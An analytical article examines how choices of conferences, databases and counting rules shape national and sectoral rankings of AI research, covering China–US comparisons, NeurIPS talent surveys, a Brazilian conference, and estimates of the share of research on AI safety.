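Ermolayeva and colleagues counted a paper as Chinese or American if at least one author had an affiliation in that country. They drew their ranked conferences from three lists: the top 100 in Microsoft Academic, the 176 AI conferences in CORE and the 40 on the China Computer Federation's list. The final sample contained 83 conferences.

About 35% of American conference papers appeared at these 83 conferences, compared with 14% of Chinese ones. At all other conferences, China had 2.2 times as many papers as the United States. The researchers conclude that American scientists focus more on highly rated conferences. Travel costs, visas and the appeal of regional meetings could also contribute. The study does not establish whether Chinese authors prefer conferences in Asia.

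According to the study's abstract, American conference papers attract more citations, but in its data for the 83 conferences, Chinese papers averaged more citations in every year except 2012 and 2018. At IJCAI, for example, Chinese papers averaged 34 citations and American papers averaged 24.

The claim in the abstract seems to rest on a different measure, which compares a country's citations per paper with the average for the same conference and year. American papers beat the average at 37 conferences and Chinese papers at 18. This measure gives a small regional meeting the same weight as AAAI, so a country can beat the average at more conferences and still have fewer citations per paper overall. The American result for AAAI is also wrong, since the table lists 104,046 citations for American papers there but only 102,634 for the entire conference.

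National rankings also differ between journals and conferences. In 2021 the AI Index reported that China led in citations to journal articles, while the United States led at conferences. A study of only one type of venue would have missed this difference.

### Journals and conferences in one sample

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, a study from November 2026, uses papers from both conferences and journals, 41 of the former and 139 of the latter. The conferences are the 40 that the China Computer Federation lists for AI, plus ICLR. The corpus has 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021 and excludes workshop papers and papers without an abstract or author information.

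In this sample, China overtook the United States in share of papers in 2018. The United States still had the largest share of high-impact papers in 2016, at 28%. High-impact papers are the 5% of each year's papers with the most citations after five years, so 2016 is the last year with complete data. The study therefore can't show whether China had also caught up in high-impact papers by 2018.

The study's main subject is what each country specialises in. A statistical model sorted the words in titles and abstracts into 150 topics and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. The researchers then calculated a country's specialisation in a topic, known as revealed comparative advantage:

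Specialisation = topic's share of the country's papers ÷ topic's share of all papers

If image processing made up 12% of a country's papers and 8% of all papers, the value would be 1.5. Anything above 1 counts as a specialisation.

The six most productive countries wrote 60% of the papers and had different strengths. The United States specialised in many topics, especially language processing and robotics. China specialised in computer vision and in older statistical methods such as clustering. Japan was strong in robotics and manufacturing, Germany in language processing, and France in mathematical topics. The United Kingdom had a few specialisations in language processing and classic algorithms.

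Because of these differences, the subjects of the chosen conferences can affect a national ranking. Adding CVPR and ICCV to a study should raise China's share, and adding ACL and EMNLP should raise the American share. The same differences may help explain the split that the AI Index found in 2021, because journals publish more work on fuzzy logic, which the study places near the older methods that China specialises in.

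The researchers also asked how countries acquire new specialisations. They treated two topics as close if the same people tended to write about both. For each country and topic, they then calculated:

Density = closeness to topics the country already specialises in ÷ closeness to all topics

Countries were more likely to take up a topic in the following decade if its density was high. Papers that fitted a country's existing strengths were also more likely to have a high impact. Papers with a fit of about 0.6 were four times as likely to have a high impact as those with a fit of 0.1.

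This second result may partly reflect differences between countries, because the statistical model controls for the number of authors, international and company co-authors, year and subfield, but not for country. American papers could fit their country's strengths well because the United States has so many, and be cited more for unrelated reasons such as better funding.

### Papers at NeurIPS and IJCAI

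China accounted for 13.6% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, second to the United States, according to figures collected by Zhao, Gu and colleagues in *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022). The figures treat American multinationals as American wherever their staff work, so a paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts for the United States. They therefore understate the research done in China.

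The dataset Zhao and colleagues built to study citations shows how much data cleaning can change a national share. They started with 9,460 NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021 and removed 4,038 whose authors were missing from AMiner, a Chinese database. They then removed papers from large multinationals, papers from more than one region and papers from outside China, the United States and Europe. Of the 1,792 papers left, 34% were Chinese, about twice China's share of the whole conference in 2021. The researchers acknowledge that using AMiner probably favoured Chinese papers.

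Authors disproportionately cited work from their own region. Chinese papers received 21% of the citations from other Chinese papers, but only 9% of those from American papers. A country's citation total therefore depends partly on how many papers its own researchers write. As Chinese output grows, citations to Chinese work will grow too, even if researchers in other countries don't cite it more often.

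In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. They counted each distinct institution on a paper, so a professor who also works for a company adds one to the counts for both the university and the company. A ranking of cities can differ from a ranking of countries because it favours countries that concentrate their research in a few places.

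For 2026, Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports figures that the organisers of IJCAI presented at the closing ceremony:

- **Submissions:** China sent more than 4,000, over 60% of the total.
- **Accepted papers:** China had 541. The article's breakdown by subject implies about 990 in all, which would make China's share about 55%.
- **Registrations:** China had 669, or 26%, just two more than Germany, the host country.

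A reporter at the conference saw far fewer Chinese participants than had registered, and a vice-chair of the programme committee blamed visa refusals. Attendance would therefore be a poor measure of a country's research. Submission counts would not be much better, since reviewers accepted only 13.3% of the papers submitted from China.

### NeurIPS authors as the world's top researchers

Some researchers rank countries by people instead of papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, defined top AI researchers as people with papers at NeurIPS. Its 2023 report, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, describes them as roughly the top 20% of the field, because NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022.

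An acceptance rate is a share of submitted papers, not of researchers. Many AI researchers never submit to NeurIPS, and a person with five submissions has five chances of getting in. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025 by the trackers' counts, so the 2025 authors are a less exclusive group than the 2019 authors.

National rankings can depend on how selective the sample is. In an earlier study based on NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about 25% of the work in a broader upper tier. If that difference persisted, accepting more papers would have raised China's share even if neither country's research had changed.

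The Carnegie Endowment took over the project and published the latest edition in September 2026. It used AI tools to trace the education and workplaces of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The Economist (2026) applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors:

| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | The Economist |
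|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 34% | 32% |
| First degree from China | 57% | About 50% |
| Chinese graduates working in China | 69% | 68% |

Both samples put China ahead, but the smaller one would be weak evidence by itself. Co-authors often work in the same country, so 4,000 authors from 600 papers give a less precise estimate than 4,000 authors picked independently. If the authors were independent, China's five-point lead would have a 95% sampling error of about 2.6 points. If each paper's authors all worked in one country, the error would be 6.6 points, which is larger than the lead. The true error is between these two figures.

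The size of the fall in the American share since 2022 is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment puts the 2022 share at 46%, while Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 42%, although both draw on MacroPolo's project. The fall is therefore either 12 points or eight.

### Talent flows and a single conference

These surveys sample different people each time, so they cannot show directly who moved. Sheehan and Zhuang instead followed the same people over time. MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 who had taken their first degree in China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. With 100 people, the 95% range for the share who stayed is about 79% to 92%.

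China's rise at NeurIPS must therefore have come mostly from new authors, not from established researchers leaving the United States. The follow-up includes only people who had published at NeurIPS by 2019, so it cannot show what younger researchers do. The Economist studied a broader group and found that the share of Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

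Researchers can also drop out of the sample without leaving the country. The Economist notes that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive company laboratories, while Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Suppose each country has 1,000 top researchers, of whom 500 publish at NeurIPS. If 100 of the American authors join companies that don't publish, the American share of these authors falls from 50% to 44%, although each country still has 1,000 top researchers.

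For small countries, samples are often too small to measure flows. MacroPolo warns in *Regional Dives* that its sample for the whole Middle East had fewer than 35 people, which gives a sampling error of about 17 percentage points for a share near 50%. On the same page, it reports that Singapore had lost 65% of its top talent since 2019. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment ranked two Singaporean universities among the world's top 20 institutions for such researchers. Singapore may have recovered, or the reported loss may have been largely sampling error.

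### How to divide a paper between countries

Nearly half of the papers from 2020 in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* had authors in more than one country, so the rule for dividing them matters. Consider a paper with three authors:

- a doctoral student at Stanford, listed first, whose first degree is from Peking University;
- a professor at Stanford with an American first degree;
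- a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory with a Chinese first degree.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each country | 1 | 1 |
| Equal credit to each country | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal credit to each author | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First author's workplace only | 1 | 0 |
| Employer's home country | 1 | 0 |
| Country of first degree, by author | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The rule for crediting papers with authors in more than one country can change which country leads. Suppose 100 papers include 40 written only in China, 32 written only in the United States and 28 with two authors in the United States and one in China. If each country gets full credit for every paper with an author there, China has 68 papers and the United States has 60. If each paper's credit is divided equally among its authors, the United States leads by 50.7 to 49.3.

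*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) calls dividing each paper's credit among countries the "gold standard", because growing co-authorship inflates full counts. This method is best for estimating how much of the work each country did, but giving each country full credit is better for counting the papers it helped to write.

Stanford HAI gives each country full credit for a paper, but its national shares, like its sector shares, add up to 100%. The proportion of papers with at least one Chinese author is therefore somewhat higher than 17.8%.

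Counting authors by origin instead of workplace can reverse a national ranking. Sheehan and Zhuang report that at NeurIPS 2019, 59% of authors worked in the United States and 11% in China, but 29% had taken their first degrees in China and 20% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, since a Chinese citizen who went to university in the United States counts as American.

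### Conclusions that hold across samples

China's rise appears in every sample here that covers several years, whether researchers counted all papers, the most-cited papers or NeurIPS authors. China leads in total papers in both OpenAlex and Scopus. Because the databases and counting rules differ, a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain these results.

The claim that the United States leads in the best research is much less certain. It was true of NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022 but not in 2025, and the lead among the most-cited papers of 2024 depends on how Hong Kong is counted. American research can grow even while its share falls. NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so even if the number of authors per paper had stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States would have more than doubled.

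Rankings below the top two change even more between samples. India published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024 but contributed to only four of the 100 most-cited papers. No Indian institution appeared in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking for NeurIPS 2025. Switzerland, which is too small to stand out in a count of all papers, contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited papers.

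## Research that the leading conferences leave out

The leading conferences leave out most regional research, much of some subfields and many company reports. By the formula for coverage bias, an omission distorts a result only if the missing work makes up a large share of the total and differs from the rest. A national conference can therefore be left out of a world total without distorting it, but still be essential to a claim about that country's research.

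### A national conference in Brazil

The Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems (BRACIS) is Brazil's main national AI conference. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* covers all 1,066 papers it published from 2015 to 2025. The researchers all work at Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that develops language models. Because the proceedings are behind paywalls, they downloaded the papers by hand, obtaining all but 20. They then used one of the company's models to label topics and affiliations.

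| | BRACIS | Leading conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2024 | 116 | 12,026 at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS |
| Papers on language models, 2024 | 19% | 21% at NeurIPS, 67% at ACL |
| Company-involved papers | 7.2% | 18.5% at five conferences |
| Papers sharing code | 9% (2015) to 57% (2023) | 13% (2014) to 69% (2024) |
| Papers also on arXiv | 7.4% | 65% at ICML in 2017 |
| Women among first authors | 14% | about 29% in the ACL Anthology |
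| Median citations | 2 | 20 at EMNLP, 32 at ACL, 35 at ICLR |

BRACIS resembles the leading conferences in its choice of topics. Machine learning (174 papers), language processing (171) and computer vision (162) make up about half of the total. No paper before 2020 was about language models, but by 2024 almost a fifth were, close to the share that Xia and colleagues found at NeurIPS. The definitions differ slightly, because the BRACIS count includes any paper tagged "transformers", a network design also used outside language. Even so, a researcher who had studied only the leading conferences would have been right to expect the surge in Brazil.

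Code sharing also rose in both places. The BRACIS figures are probably a little high, because the researchers searched for any link to a site such as GitHub, which would also find links to datasets and other people's software.

Companies were much less involved in the Brazilian conference than in the leading ones. The 7.2% share is close to the 6.9% that Färber and Tampakis found in their sample of journals and conferences, though the years differ and one conference can't confirm a worldwide figure. The share roughly doubled, from 3.6% in 2015 (about two papers) to 7.6% in 2025 (about 11), but with so few papers the size of the increase is uncertain.

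The companies are also different. The bank Itaú Unibanco contributed to 13 papers, IBM Research to nine, Maritaca AI to six and NeuralMind, another Brazilian language-technology company, to five. Among universities, São Paulo leads with 190 papers, followed by the federal universities of Pernambuco (82) and Ceará (68). The ten most productive academic institutions are all Brazilian public universities, and only 13% of papers have a co-author from abroad.

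Of the 2,623 authors who published at BRACIS, 80.5% appeared in only one year. On average, 16% of authors returned from one year to the next, compared with 46.5% of institutions. The researchers attribute this difference to successive groups of students passing through the same laboratories.

The difference in women's authorship is harder to interpret. The ACL Anthology covers only language research, while BRACIS covers all of AI, so the gap may come from the subject as much as from the country. The researchers also inferred gender from first names, which is unreliable for some names.

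#### Citations and Portuguese

BRACIS papers attract few citations. Even those at least three years old have a median of only four, so the inclusion of recent papers does not explain the gap with the leading conferences. The choice of database doesn't explain it either, since the BRACIS counts come from Google Scholar, which covers more sources than Semantic Scholar, the main source for the ACL, EMNLP and ICLR figures.

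BERTimbau, a version of the language model BERT for Brazilian Portuguese, is an exception, with 1,008 citations, or 15% of the total for BRACIS. Only about 1% of ACL papers have that many. All but 41 of the citing papers appeared outside BRACIS. A study of highly cited papers would miss BERTimbau if it left out regional conferences, but it would miss little else from BRACIS, where only three other papers have more than 100 citations.

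Up to 75 papers, or about 7%, are tagged as Portuguese or Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers suggest that larger international conferences would be unlikely to accept such work. That is plausible, but they have no data on rejected submissions, and some authors may prefer an audience that speaks the language. Whatever the reason, counting only ACL and EMNLP papers could seriously underestimate the amount of research on Portuguese.

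#### Whether adding BRACIS would matter

Adding BRACIS to a world total would change it very little, because its 116 papers in 2024 equal about 0.2% of the 62,030 AI conference papers in Stanford HAI's count. But if every conference outside the top five had the same share of papers with company participation as BRACIS, and the top five had 18.5%, companies would have taken part in about 9% of all AI conference papers, half the figure for the top five.

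BRACIS is also too small to represent its region. Stanford HAI attributes 1.2% of AI publications in 2024, or about 3,100 papers, to Latin America and the Caribbean. The 116 papers at BRACIS equal less than 4% of that total.

Including preprints would not fill the gap, because more than nine in ten BRACIS papers have no known arXiv version. The researchers found preprints through Semantic Scholar and may have missed some, but the difference from ICML is too large for missed preprints to be the main cause. Adding arXiv to a study of leading conferences mostly adds authors who already follow the same practices as those who publish there.

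### How much AI research is about safety

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, but researchers disagree about how much the term covers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a fairly narrow definition. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019 into four classes: safety, which centres on advanced AI and systems that pursue unintended goals; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and everything else.

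The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2%. It grew from nine papers in 2019 (0.3%) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet met, but the three conferences have similar shares, so adding it should change the percentage little. The 4.2% mostly reflects recent years, when the conferences were largest, and the average of the eight yearly shares is 2.8%.

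The post warns that its data omit workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which are a large part of safety research. It presents the count as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a description of the safety field.

#### Estimates from a broader corpus

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses CSET's merged corpus, which includes journals, smaller conferences and preprints, to estimate the amount of AI safety research. Its report *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the total number of AI articles in those years at about 1.2 million. The first update to the safety estimate, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%.

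The newest data are in tables by country, and dividing a country's article count by its share gives the total. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, a 21% share, which implies a total of about 56,000. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, a 25% share, which implies a total of about 1.84 million.

| Sample | Years | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety share |
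|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |
| ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2024 | 585 | 31,566 | 1.9% |
| ETO | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 1.2 million | about 2% |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | – | about 2% |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 1.84 million | about 3% |

Over the six years that both datasets cover, safety has a smaller share of papers at the leading conferences than in AI research generally. The conferences' headline figure is higher, at 4.2% compared with 2%, because it includes 2025 and 2026, which the ETO data do not cover.

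Even for the same years, the figures aren't comparable, because the definitions differ. ETO counts research that helps AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, when people use them in practice. This includes explainability, bias, fairness methods and tests of how systems perform in use. The LessWrong count puts much of this work in its other classes. Under ETO's definition, the share at the three conferences would almost certainly rise above 1.9%, possibly above 3%.

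The difference between the two figures would therefore combine the effect of the venues with the effect of the definition. To separate them, a researcher would have to apply the same classifier to both samples. ETO could do this fairly easily, since its corpus already includes many conference papers.

The broad estimate also has errors. ETO trained its classifier partly on labels from keyword rules and warns that the classifier produces false positives. Few AI articles are about safety, so wrongly flagging just 1% of the others would add about 18,000 articles, nearly a third of the estimated total.

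These problems do not change the conclusions that safety research is growing in both samples and that most of it appears outside the three conferences. Even if ETO's definition raised the conferences' count for 2019 to 2024 from 585 to 3,000, that would be only about 5% of the 56,000 articles.

The growth rate of safety's share is less certain. At the three conferences, the share tripled between 2019 and 2022, although the number of safety papers was small, rising from nine to 48. In the ETO data, safety research grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022 and AI research by 121%, so safety's share nearly doubled. Someone who looked only at the conferences might overestimate how quickly the whole field was turning to safety.

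#### Who does the research

Comparing successive ETO estimates can also mislead. The share of safety articles with American authors was 40% in the first estimate, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. Multiplying by the totals gives about 12,000 American articles, then 13,500, then 11,800. The number should have risen again in the third estimate, which replaced 2018 with 2024, a year with more research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions that its corpus now has more accurate author affiliations, so some of the fall is probably a correction to the data.

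The United States leads China in safety research by 21% to 12%, although China leads in AI research overall by 25% to 14%. A ranking based on all AI papers would therefore put the wrong country first for safety research.

The LessWrong count also shows that the share of safety papers linked to organisations and funders dedicated to safety fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The authors conclude that most of the growth comes from researchers outside this group. This is clearly right for the conferences, but it may not be true of the safety field as a whole, because these organisations also publish preprints, reports and blog posts, which nobody has counted in the same way.

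The same problem affects claims that a topic is neglected. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers. Only nine concern control, the effort to keep a model from doing harm even if it works against its overseers, and two concern the welfare of AI systems. Each paper was assigned one topic, so some work on control may be counted under monitoring (53 papers) or oversight (164). A researcher would need to search preprints and forums before concluding that hardly anyone studies control.

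### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines whether AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. The two groups share many concerns, but ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, while safety researchers give more attention to loss of control over advanced systems. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, checked the matches with a language model, and kept 6,442.

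The study found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. It then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

That percentage, 83.1%, seems to exclude many of the researchers who connect the two groups. The paper reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the groups, this implies 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. The share within groups is then 491 out of 591, which matches the 83.1% and leaves no room for links to authors who work on both subjects. Yet 51% of the authors in the network are labelled as working on both.

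Roytburg and Miller may have dropped the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each to one side. If they dropped them, the result describes collaboration only among specialists. The specialists are still clearly separate, since random pairing of the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors would put only about 50% of links within a group. A single ethics keyword in one paper is enough to label a safety researcher as mixed.

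Another of the paper's main findings has weaker support. The most connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller treat as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors.

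#### Whether other venues would change the result

The sample already includes two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, as well as SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The other venues are ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI, four conferences on language and the Findings series. According to the preprint of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, AIES supplied 583 papers, FAccT 890 and SaTML 130. Together these are less than 2% of the papers searched, but if all of them passed the filter, they would be about a quarter of the 6,442 that remained.

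The sample includes specialised ethics conferences but not journals. Adding journals could make the groups look further apart or closer together. Philosophers and lawyers who write about AI ethics in journals may seldom work with safety researchers, in which case including them would make the groups look further apart. But the rule that authors need two papers removed 78% of the people in the sample. Counting journals would bring back someone with one paper at FAccT and five in journals, who might have co-authors in both groups.

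The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Roytburg and Miller cite, has more than 90 authors, and 90 co-authors form 4,005 pairs. If the authors came from both groups, this report alone would add many links between them.

The separation among specialists is probably strong enough to remain if journals were included, but the exact percentage is much less certain. Rerunning the analysis without AIES and FAccT, and then with a few ethics journals, would show how much the percentage depends on the choice of venues.

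### Knowledge representation and planning

Some long-established subjects have small conferences of their own. Knowledge representation is the study of how to store facts and rules so that a program can reason with them, and planning is the study of how a program can choose a series of actions to reach a goal. According to Stanford HAI, the main knowledge representation conference, KR, drew 180 people in 2025 and the main planning conference, ICAPS, drew 270, compared with 26,380 at NeurIPS.

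Attendance greatly understates how much research continues on these subjects. Stanford HAI labelled 20,590 AI publications from 2024 as work on knowledge-based systems, 11,500 as work on logic and reasoning, and 52,990 as work on language processing. Knowledge-based systems had 39% as many publications as language processing, although KR had only 1.4% as many participants as ACL and EMNLP combined. A publication can have several labels, and a label need not reflect its main topic, so the true publication ratio may be lower, but it is still far above the ratio of participants.

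Adding the KR and ICAPS papers to a count of papers from leading conferences would barely change the total or the share from companies. It could change the evidence for a claim that AI researchers have abandoned logic or planning. A study of only the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would be especially poor evidence for that claim. Including AAAI and IJCAI would add some of the logic and planning papers missing from those three.

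### Medicine and engineering

Medical applications are a far larger omission. ETO counted nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, or about 10% of AI research. AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS published 45,089 main-track papers in those years. Even if all of them had been about medicine, more than three quarters of the medical articles would have appeared elsewhere.

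Leaving out medical journals can reverse the ranking of the United States and China. American authors contributed to 21% of the medical articles and Chinese authors to 15%, although China leads in AI research overall. Comparing the two countries' research on AI in medicine therefore requires data from medical journals.

Broad data also change the list of leading companies. According to ETO, State Grid, China's main electricity company, published 1,834 AI articles between 2019 and 2024, more than Baidu, Meta or Nvidia. Its articles averaged ten citations, compared with 71 for Baidu and 112 for Meta. A study of how many companies do AI research would need to include State Grid, though a study of influential companies could reasonably leave it out.

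### African research

Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 0.8% of AI publications from 2024 in Stanford HAI's count, but the region is unknown for 37% of publications. If those publications came from each region in the same proportions as the rest, Sub-Saharan Africa's share would be 1.3%.

African papers may be more likely than others to lack this information. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck compared how databases cover journals based in Africa, in all subjects, in *Coverage and metadata availability of African publications in OpenAlex*. OpenAlex, the database behind Stanford HAI's count, had 1.06 million articles from these journals for 1996 to 2022, while Scopus had 393,000 and Web of Science 358,000. OpenAlex also contained 98% of the articles with a usable DOI on African Journals Online, a website for African research, but that check covered fewer than half of the site's articles because most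 have no DOI.

OpenAlex had far more of the articles but less information about each. It identified an author's institution for only 49%, compared with 95% in Scopus. Among articles with a DOI that appeared in neither Scopus nor Web of Science, the figure was 37%. The articles that only OpenAlex includes are therefore the most likely to be classed as "unknown" when papers are counted by country. Switching to a broader database adds African papers to the world total but may not increase Africa's share.

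These results are only a rough guide to AI because they cover every subject, and because journals based in Africa can publish authors from anywhere and African researchers can publish abroad. But even if Africa's true share of AI research were twice the recorded 0.8%, China, the United States and India would rank in the same order. The omission matters more for claims about Africa itself, such as which African countries are producing more research or which universities lead.

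### Company work outside the proceedings

Companies release some of their most important work without submitting a paper to any conference. The research group Epoch AI compiles a list of notable AI models by hand. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025, while universities alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of their training data.

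Adding one paper for each of the 87 industry models would raise Stanford HAI's total of 258,000 publications by 0.03% and hardly change industry's 11.5% share. But the missing work does change the conclusion about companies' role in building advanced AI. Paper counts measure that role poorly, so the 11.5% share is a badly misleading guide to it.

Counting output other than conference papers brings new difficulties. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index. It uses a language model to identify the safety research from the titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, though the author notes that the fall may only reflect Anthropic publicising more of its other work. The author also warns that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in an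 index of papers.

Some of the companies' safety research does reach the leading conferences. In the LessWrong count, Google DeepMind staff were on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Many were joint papers that other institutions led, and DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. These numbers do not show which company does the most safety research, because each company chooses what to submit, what to post on its own website and what to keep private.
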